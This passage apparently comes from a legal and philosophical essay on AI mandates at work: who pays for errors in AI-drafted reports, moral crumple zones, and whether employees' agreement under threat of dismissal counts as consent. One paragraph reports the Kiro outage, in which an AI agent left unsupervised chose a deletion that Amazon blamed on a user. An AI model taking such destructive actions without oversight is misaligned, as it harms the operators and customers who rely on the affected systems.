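Professional standing is at risk mainly in law and medicine, where a regulator can take away a person's licence. Consultants often have no such regulator. Deloitte's $1.6 million report on health staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador contained at least four invented citations. The province's accounting regulator said in May 2026 that it could not investigate because the contract was with Deloitte's consulting company, not its registered accounting firm (Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*). Without such a regulator, a consultant can't lose a licence over a fake citation and has no professional rule to cite when a manager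 wants the report sent out unchecked.

### Dividing the loss between employer and employee

An employer that has paid for an employee's carelessness under vicarious liability may try to recover the money from the employee. English, Californian and German law treat such claims very differently.

The leading English case is *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957). Martin Lister, a lorry driver, reversed into his father, who worked for the same company. The company's insurer paid the father's damages, then sued the son in the company's name. The House of Lords ruled three to two that the son had broken an unwritten term of his contract to take reasonable care and must repay the whole sum. The decision was so unpopular that employers' liability insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded with someone or acted wilfully. An employer that has paid the damages itself can still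 sue, though few do.

An English employer that was itself at fault cannot expect an employee to repay all the damages. In *Jones v Manchester Corporation* (1952), a patient died after an inexperienced hospital doctor gave an anaesthetic wrongly. The hospital board wanted the doctor to cover the damages, but the Court of Appeal made the board pay 80% of them because it had not supervised the doctor properly.

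California starts from the opposite rule. Under section 2802 of its Labor Code, an employer must cover whatever employees necessarily lose as a direct result of doing their job or obeying the employer's directions. Employees cannot waive this right, but they lose it if they believed the directions were unlawful when they obeyed them. Section 2865 makes an employee liable to the employer for a "culpable degree of negligence". In disputes about pay, California's courts have treated losses from ordinary mistakes as a cost of doing business. It is less clear how bad a mistake must be to count as culpable.

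German labour courts divide the loss by degree of fault. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share for ordinary negligence, and usually everything for gross negligence or deliberate harm. Judges set the share by considering the employee's pay, the danger of the work and whether the employer could have insured against the loss. They can also reduce the bill for gross negligence if it is out of proportion to the employee's pay. In 2010 the Federal Labour Court limited a cleaner's liability to a year's wages, €3,840, after she pressed the wrong button on an MRI scanner, shutting it down and causing tens of thousands of euros of damage. If the injured party sues the employee directly, the employer must still cover its own share of the loss.

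### One loss of 100,000 under three laws

Suppose a consultant earns 4,000 a month (in pounds, dollars or euros, depending on the country) and has to use her firm's AI tool. She overlooks an invented figure in a report, and a client who relies on it loses 100,000. The firm, which has no insurance, pays the client in full and tries to recover the money from her.

We first assume that the firm did nothing wrong and that she had enough time to check. For Germany, we also assume that the court sets her share at a quarter for ordinary negligence and caps it at a year's pay for gross negligence. Real courts could choose other figures.

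| Her fault | England | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight negligence | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary negligence | 100,000 | 0 | 25,000 |
| Gross negligence | 100,000 | Up to 100,000 | 48,000 |

Now suppose the report needed six hours of checking and the firm gave her one. An English court that followed *Jones* might reduce her share to 20,000, which is still five months' pay. A German court would count the firm's fault against it and might find her own fault only slight, in which case she would owe nothing. In California she would probably owe nothing anyway, unless she had been grossly careless with the hour she had.

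These rules cover only financial liability. A firm that cannot recover any money from the consultant may still give her a bad appraisal or, in most of the United States, dismiss her at will. For many employees, these are greater dangers than a lawsuit, since their employer is unlikely to sue them for a sum they could never pay.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over a machine. She compares that person to the front of a car, which is built to crumple in a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology, and the company behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

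One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a control room light suggested it was closed, because the light showed only that the system had ordered the valve to close. Operators misread the situation and made it worse. They received much of the blame, although they had acted on misleading information from a badly designed control room.

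Elish's idea applies only when a person had limited control over what happened and others blame them as if they had much more. It doesn't cover someone who carelessly misuses a tool they fully control, because that person is at fault.

By that test, the dismissed law clerk in *Lifetime Well* is the clearest example in the table, but an imperfect one, because the clerk had been told to check every citation and the judge put the responsibility back on the supervisor. The Kiro outage fits in part, because Amazon blamed a "user" for a deletion that Kiro had chosen, and so defended a product it also sells to outside customers. But the engineer, who remains anonymous, chose to let Kiro act without supervision, and no public punishment has been reported.

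The idea doesn't fit the senior lawyers well. In *Wadsworth*, Rudwin Ayala could have looked up the cases the software gave him, and his supervisor had the authority to read the motions before they were filed. In *Ayinde*, the judge explicitly cleared a paralegal who had followed instructions, so a court can refuse to put the blame on the most junior person.

Deloitte paid the refund itself and its chief executive apologised, the reverse of a crumple zone. The partner who left had led the project and so had more control over it than the staff below. At Politico, a ruling sought by the journalists' union also held management responsible for the company's products. In both cases, someone outside management could hold the employer to account. The Australian government could withhold future contracts, and the union had an enforceable agreement.

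Defenders of a personal duty to check can reply that the burden is fair because it preserves human judgement. People who don't have to answer for a draft have little reason to read it, and their signatures mean nothing. The duty also gives professionals some power over their employers, because a lawyer who must answer for a filing has grounds to refuse to sign it. Removing the duty could make it easier for employers to do without the professional.

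This is a good argument for giving someone this duty, but holding that person responsible for errors is fair only if they have the time to check, the information to recognise mistakes and the authority to reject the draft. Without these, the employer gets the savings from faster work while the employee takes the risk.

### When there is no time to check

No court appears to have decided whether an AI mandate changes the standard of care, which is how careful a person must be to avoid liability for negligence. Existing law suggests that a mandate usually would not change what an employee owes to outsiders. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1987), the English Court of Appeal judged a junior doctor by the post he held, whatever his experience. One judge accepted that a doctor in an emergency might be excused a mistake, but a deadline an employer sets to save money is hardly an emergency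 and should not reduce the protection a patient or client gets.

An employer that leaves too little time could, however, be negligent itself. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed that failing to take a precaution is careless if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the consultant's six-hour check costs the firm 100 an hour, or 600. If 2% of AI drafts contain an error that would cost a client 100,000, and the check would catch it, the expected loss without a check is 2,000. Skipping the check is therefore careless. But the consultant with only one hour could not choose to spend the other five, and the manager who set the deadline could.

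The lack of time for checks therefore matters most when the employer and employee divide the loss. Butler Snow's policy protected it in Alabama, where the judge was deciding whom to punish rather than who should pay. In an English or German dispute with the consultant, a policy requiring checks that the timetable made impossible would probably protect the employer less.

The consultant would still have to explain how she used her hour. If she spent it checking the figures most likely to hurt the client and warned her manager in writing that the rest were unchecked, she would have a strong defence against the firm's claim. If she sent the report without opening it, the short deadline would excuse much less. In California, warning the manager carries a small risk, because she could lose her indemnity if her message showed that she believed the instruction was unlawful, though not if she only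 thought the deadline was unwise.

The AI tool's log might help settle the dispute, since it could show when the draft appeared and how long she had before the report went out. The firm would normally hold that log, and a consultant who had already lost her job might need a court order to see it.

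## Whether agreement under threat of dismissal is consent

A doctor who is responsible for mistakes in an AI-written note may have agreed to use the software only to keep her job. Whether that agreement counts as consent matters because much of the law depends on consent. In the United States, as Pozen and Levinson (2026) note, consent distinguishes an enforceable contract from a non-binding promise, and a neighbour's visit from trespass. Philosophers disagree about how much pressure makes consent invalid. Some legal scholars think debates about consent at work obscure the more important question of what employers should be allowed to demand.

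### One instruction, three people

Suppose a hospital tells three people to use an AI tool or lose the job. Ana is applying to be a clerk, and the advertisement says that AI will draft her letters. Ben has translated the hospital's leaflets for ten years and would correct machine translations instead. Chloe, a pharmacist, would have to rely on software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations, and she believes it misses too many. All three need the work, so they agree.

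### Threats, offers and the baseline

Philosopher Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) separates threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events, which philosophers call the baseline. A threat makes refusing worse than the baseline, while an offer makes accepting better. For Nozick, a threat coerces someone only if it is part of the reason they comply. The hospital therefore does not coerce Ben if he would happily have switched to correcting machine drafts anyway.

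Ana receives an offer rather than a threat, because refusing leaves her where she was before she saw the advertisement. According to the encyclopedia article *Coercive Wage Offers*, most theories of the past century hold that only threats can coerce. On those theories, her agreement is valid however badly she needs the money.

Ben's case is harder. He expected to go on translating, which makes the proposal a threat. But the hospital could reply that new software is a normal part of any job. Nozick's "expected" covers both what people predict and what morality requires, and when the two differ, he suggested using whichever the recipient would prefer. Ben would prefer to keep translating. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought such a baseline unstable. The lecture handout *Coercion* (2026) explains that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before but is only making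 them a poorer offer. Perhaps the hospital, too, is only offering Ben a worse job.

Chloe faces a threat on either reading of "expected". She had no reason to predict losing her job for using her judgement, and it is presumably morally wrong to punish a pharmacist for protecting patients.

Nozick later argued, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. On this view, if the hospital has the right to dismiss its staff at will, Ben chooses voluntarily, even though the 1969 essay would class the proposal as a threat.

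David Zimmerman objected to this approach in a 1981 article also titled *Coercive Wage Offers*. People condemn coercion because it undermines freedom, he argued, so a test for it should begin with whether the employer is actively keeping the worker from a better alternative, rather than with who has which rights. Someone who kidnaps a man, takes him to an island and offers him the island's only job is coercing him, even though the job is better than starving. A factory owner on the island who had no part in the kidnapping might exploit the man but would not be coercing him. By this test, the hospital's proposal looks much worse if Ben's contract also bars him from working for its competitors.

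### Agreement that is void only if the threat is wrongful

In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer drew on how American courts treat contracts, confessions and plea bargains. He argued that coercion makes an agreement void only if the proposal is wrongful, usually because it would leave the person worse off than they have a right to be, and if the person has no reasonable alternative to accepting.

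Ana has no right to the clerk's job, so her agreement counts as consent. Whether Ben's does depends on what the hospital owes him. He might have a right to keep translating if his contract describes him as a translator or if the law requires good cause for dismissal. An at-will employee has no such legal right, but the test is a moral one, so Ben could still argue that the hospital owes him something for ten years of good work.

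Chloe's case depends largely on the evidence. If the software does miss dangerous combinations, the hospital is wrong to threaten her with dismissal for refusing to rely on it. But if the hospital has good data showing that the software catches more errors than pharmacists do, her sincere belief is not enough to make the proposal wrongful. It could still be wrong to dismiss her without looking into her concerns.

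Even if the hospital is in the wrong, Chloe's agreement may count as consent if three other employers nearby are hiring pharmacists. This makes the most employable people the easiest to bind, which sounds odd, but the hospital can deserve blame for making the threat while Chloe remains responsible for agreeing when she could reasonably have left.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer held that several baselines are useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue. A court deciding whether Ben's new contract binds him might therefore ask about his rights. A manager deciding how much to blame him for a mistranslation might care more about how little choice he had.

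### If all wage bargains are partly coercive

The American lawyer and economist Robert Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, thought that every wage bargain involved coercion. He wrote that although no law forbids eating, property law forbids a person without money to eat any food unless its owner agrees. It also keeps them from using the land and machines they would need to make a living alone, so they must work for somebody who owns property. Any one employer's threat to withhold wages is stronger when other jobs are harder to find.

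Workers exert pressure too, because they can withhold their labour, and Hale thought this helped explain why they earn more than they need to survive. He was willing to call high wages coercive as well.

On this view Ana, Ben and Chloe all agree under coercion, and how much coercion each faces has little to do with who was told in advance. If Ana has been unemployed for a year, she is under more pressure than Chloe. But Hale insisted that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it". He also warned that people who use the word only for wrongful pressure may reason in a circle, calling pressure they dislike coercive and then condemning it because it is coercive.

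Wertheimer's account can avoid circularity if the threat is wrongful for a reason, such as a broken promise, that doesn't depend on whether the agreement is binding. Whether an employee has consented then depends almost entirely on what rights employees have, so people who disagree about those rights will disagree about who has consented.

*Are Markets Coercive?* reports that progressive legal scholars and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now quote Hale to criticise capitalism, but it disputes their conclusion. Hale's argument applies just as much to the alternatives to capitalism. He wrote that putting public officials or an elected union in charge of a factory would "merely transfer the constraining power to a different set of persons". The change might leave people with more real freedom or less, depending on how the new managers used that power.

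The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson cares more about whether managers have to answer to their workers. In *Private Government* (2017), she compares most American workplaces to dictatorships, because managers can give orders and punish disobedience while workers generally have no say. In her view, being subject to that power wrongs workers even if a kind manager never abuses it. Ana's advance notice therefore does not remove the problem, because she has agreed not only to AI-drafted letters but also to work under a manager who can change the rules next month.

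The Economic Policy Institute's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on ‘Private Government’* lists common replies to Anderson, including that workers can quit and that people consent to unequal relationships all the time. It argues that such claims need supporting evidence about how labour markets work. Anderson compares quitting to emigrating from one dictatorship when most other countries are dictatorships too. The comparison becomes more apt as AI mandates spread, since Ben gains little by moving to another hospital with the same translation tool.

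Anderson's account explains why a mandate can be objectionable even when everyone has agreed to it, but it does not settle whether Ben consented. If the hospital's staff elected a council and the council voted for the translation tool, Anderson would have much less to criticise, but Ben might still have opposed it.

### When the law should look past consent

Samuel Bagenstos builds on Hale's argument in *Consent, Coercion, and Employment Law* (2020). He argues that when judges say a worker consented, they are really making a judgement about policy or morality, often without defending it. He compares two Supreme Court decisions from 2018. In *Epic Systems*, the Court treated workers as having agreed to resolve disputes by individual arbitration, although their employers had made this a condition of the job. In *Janus*, it said that government employees were compelled to pay union fees, which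 were also a condition of the job.

The employees in both *Janus* and *Epic Systems* could have looked for work elsewhere. In *Janus*, the Court treated the job as fixed and noted that employees could not keep it without paying the fee, but in *Epic Systems* it assumed that anyone who disliked the terms could work somewhere else. An AI mandate looks like compulsion under the *Janus* approach and like free agreement under the approach in *Epic Systems*.

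Bagenstos points out that imposing a new condition on at-will employees is equivalent to firing them and offering them the job back on new terms. Ben's ten years therefore give him no better legal claim than Ana has. Because consent cannot settle whether a new condition is acceptable, Bagenstos suggests that courts dealing with an invasion of privacy might weigh the harm to the worker's autonomy or equality against the employer's reasons.

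Some courts have refused to consider the pressure behind an employee's agreement. In a 1989 Texas case, an employee argued that her consent to a urine test would not be real because she needed her job to live. The judges replied that there could not be "one law of contracts for the rich and another for the poor". The Restatement of Employment Law, an influential summary of American law, is more sympathetic and says that consent given to get or keep a job does not in itself excuse an employer's intrusion on privacy. But it also lets employers reduce what staff can expect to keep private by giving them notice, which Bagenstos criticises for reintroducing consent. An employer might use the same loophole by warning staff that it will read their AI prompts.

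An employee's consent counts least when the agreement could harm someone else. Most US states make an exception to at-will employment for dismissals that violate public policy, and courts tend to apply it where outsiders would be harmed. Bagenstos writes that an employee's consent "cannot legitimate the harm an action imposes on third parties". Chloe's agreement therefore does not make it acceptable to expose patients to unsafe software. Any legal protection she has is mainly for the patients' sake, and she might have no claim over a tool that made only her working life miserable.

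### Where the verdicts part

| | Ana, told in advance | Ben, after ten years | Chloe, who thinks the tool unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick (1969) | An offer, so no coercion | A threat, if he could expect to keep translating | A threat |
| Wertheimer | Valid | Void if he has a right to his old work and no reasonable alternative | Void if the threat is wrongful and she has no reasonable alternative |
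| Hale | Partly coerced | Partly coerced | Partly coerced |
| Anderson | Does not justify unaccountable power | Does not justify unaccountable power | Does not justify unaccountable power |
| Bagenstos | Cannot settle what the hospital may demand | Same as Ana, if he is an at-will employee | Cannot excuse harm to patients |

The theories disagree most about Ben's case because the answer depends on the baseline. Someone who starts from the job he has held for ten years would see the hospital as taking something away, while someone who starts from what it legally owes an at-will employee would see it as making a new offer. We can't tell from the facts of his case which baseline to use. But his ten years in the job do seem to matter, because people take on mortgages and turn down other work in the reasonable belief that their job will continue. An employer that has encouraged this belief has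 less excuse for treating him like a new applicant.

The disagreement over Ana has a different source. Nozick and Wertheimer look at what the hospital has done to her, and it has only advertised a job. Hale and Anderson look at the economic and legal system that led her to seek work there. They may well be right about that system, but it affects nearly every job, so it gives her no special complaint about AI.

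### The best defence of a mandate

A defender of the hospital would do better to concede that its staff are under pressure and argue that taking a job means agreeing to follow instructions that nobody can list in advance. *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951), by the economist Herbert Simon, models this kind of agreement. The worker accepts a wage and lets the employer choose a task later from an agreed set. The worker will sign if the wage makes up for the range of tasks the employer might pick. Both sides can gain, because the employer can wait to see what needs doing and the worker gets a steady income.

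Ben has worked on these terms for years. The hospital has probably changed his word processor and his email without asking him, and he would have thought it strange if it had asked. If every new tool needed each employee's consent, one reluctant person could block an improvement that would help patients and colleagues. The Economic Policy Institute says US courts have reasoned similarly, letting employers change terms unilaterally because businesses must adapt to the market, though the institute is critical of the practice. Ben can also leave if he dislikes the result. If enough translators leave, the hospital will have to pay more or reconsider.

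For ordinary changes in method this argument is convincing. It is less so when leaving is expensive. Suppose Ben earns $4,000 a month, would need five months to find another post and would earn 10% less there for two years. Ignoring unemployment benefits, leaving would cost him

5 × $4,000 + 24 × $400 = $29,600.

He would therefore put up with any change he considered less bad than losing $29,600. When he agrees, the hospital cannot tell whether he likes the tool or hates it almost enough to quit. Anderson, quoted by Bagenstos, calls quitting "an odd kind of countervailing power" because it typically hurts workers more than the worst punishment a boss can impose.

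A defender could fairly answer that a good job is always hard to leave. An employer that pays above the market rate gives its employees more to lose by leaving, and it would be perverse for it to have less authority because it treats them well. The fact that Ben would lose a lot by leaving does not show that the hospital's demand is wrong, but it does make his decision to stay poor evidence that he accepts the demand.

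Exit costs also explain why telling Ana early matters. She loses little by turning down the new job if she learns about the AI tool while she still has her old one, but if she learns about it on her first morning, after resigning, she is nearly in Ben's position. Employers sometimes present important terms only on the first day. In *Lamps Plus* (2019), another arbitration case that Bagenstos discusses, the employee signed the agreement that day as one of several documents.

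Even if Ben agreed to reasonable changes when he took the job ten years ago, that agreement may not cover AI. Simon's set *X* has limits, and neither Ben nor the hospital could have had today's AI in mind at the time. He surely agreed to use new dictionaries and software, but it is much less obvious that he agreed to stop translating. If the hospital alone decides what is reasonable, the limits mean nothing. Bagenstos also cites research showing that many at-will employees wrongly believe the law protects them from arbitrary dismissal. If Ben is one of them, he misunderstood the most important term of the bargain that supposedly covers the new tool.

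The defence is weakest for Chloe, because patients never agreed to anything in her contract. She and the hospital cannot include tasks in *X* that wrong somebody else. This does not entitle her to refuse any software she distrusts. The hospital has duties to patients too, and these could justify requiring her to use the tool if a proper trial showed that it prevented deaths. They would also require the hospital to run the trial and to listen when she reported a failure.

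### Whether later approval can justify earlier compulsion

Some employees who resent a tool at first may come to like it, as the Chinese salespeople in the three-week trial apparently did. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested in "Paternalism" (1972) that parents who restrict a child are making a kind of wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of it. An employer might make the same wager about its staff.

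The analogy is weak, since employees are adults and the employer is usually acting for its own benefit. Even when employees come to approve, their approval can be misleading, because people tend to get used to what they cannot change. Compulsion may therefore produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. The salespeople are a better case than most, because the evidence suggests that they learned from results rather than just forming a habit.

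But the salespeople could like the algorithm and still object to having been forced to use it, and nobody reported asking them about the compulsion. After the trial they used it for around 37% of bookings on average, so they still chose teachers by hand most of the time. Those who liked the algorithm also cannot approve the compulsion on behalf of colleagues who left during the trial.

Later approval also does not exist when the employer issues the order, and it may never come. If approval alone justified the order, two employers could give the same instruction with the same information, and only the one that later won approval would have acted permissibly. It seems more sensible to judge the order by what the employer knew at the time, including how likely the tool was to help and how easily staff could stop using it.

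A contract made under duress is generally voidable, so the victim can cancel it or, once the pressure is over, affirm it. In *The Atlantic Baron* (1979), a shipbuilder demanded an extra 10% partway through a contract, and the buyer paid because it could not risk losing the ship. An English court found that this was economic duress, but held that the buyer had affirmed the deal by waiting about eight months after delivery before trying to recover the money.

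The buyer had its ship by then and could complain safely. An employee who stays silent for eight months may still be afraid of losing the job, so the same silence is much weaker evidence of what they think. If Ben could go back to translating and freely chose to keep the tool, he would have little left to complain about, but his choice would not show that the hospital was entitled to threaten him.

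### How much consent the actual cases involved

In *Consent in Contracts of Employment* (2023), Maayan Niezna and Guy Davidov doubt that anyone can draw a clear line between consent and coercion in ordinary jobs. They place employees' agreement on a continuum from enthusiastic choice to duress. The cases of AI use and monitoring can be compared similarly, by asking which conditions of good consent each met.

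| Case | Information | Real option to refuse | Freedom from penalty | Can withdraw later | Collective voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedTech's query quota | Some staff never learned that the target had halved | No | No, warnings and fines | No | None reported |
| Law360's AI checker | Unclear what refusal would cost | Could reject the edits but not the tool | No, discipline possible | No | Petition without legal force |
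| Screenwriters' use of AI | Contract states the rule | Yes | Yes, on the current job | Yes | Binding contract |
| Performers' digital replicas | Detailed description of each use | Yes, but may cost the role | Not for the first role | New uses generally need new consent | Binding contract |
| AI tools at MetLife in France | Owed to the works council | None reported | Unknown | Suspended only until consultation ended | Consultation, no veto |
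| ChatGPT at the Hamburg firm | Guidelines and a manual | Yes | None reported | Yes | Works council lost in court |
| David Durman's exemption | He knew what he was refusing | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the university may review it | Not needed |
| Kaiser's AI scribe | Little about the recordings | Yes, formally | Doubtful for therapists with late notes | Unclear | Union steward can object |

Freedom from penalty seems to have done the most to make agreement genuine. The performers' contract provides the clearest comparison. An actor who refuses a replica for a first film may lose the part, but one who refuses its reuse in a second film keeps the part they already have. The actor has about equally good information each time, so the smaller penalty for refusing makes the second agreement more voluntary.

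One Kaiser therapist was able to decline the AI scribe, but that option was worth much less to a colleague who already faced discipline over late notes. Amazon's engineers can now report that AI does not help with their work, but their managers still see the usage figures. European data protection regulators treat fear of a penalty as enough by itself to invalidate consent.

Better information alone did little. Niezna and Davidov propose several ways to improve it, such as putting the agreement in writing and in plain language, calculating what it will cost the employee, and paying for independent advice. They also suggest letting the employee withdraw during a cooling-off period of perhaps 10 or 30 days. These measures would help Ben understand the change to his job, but if withdrawing still means dismissal, he only gets more time to consider the same two options. Niezna and Davidov warn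 that consent may not be free even when an employer has followed every procedure.

Collective voice is harder to rank. Screenwriters could refuse to use AI without losing their current job because their union had won that right by striking, and few of them could have won it alone. Workers' representatives with less power achieved much less. Law360 still required staff to use its checker a month after the union's petition, and French works councils can only delay a tool's introduction. German works councils can block some systems outright, but they decide for all workers rather than letting each one choose.

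Durman had no union, but he still obtained an exemption, which most of the others lacked, because his job did not depend on AI. If his job comes to depend on it and the university withdraws the exemption, he will face the same choice as Ben.
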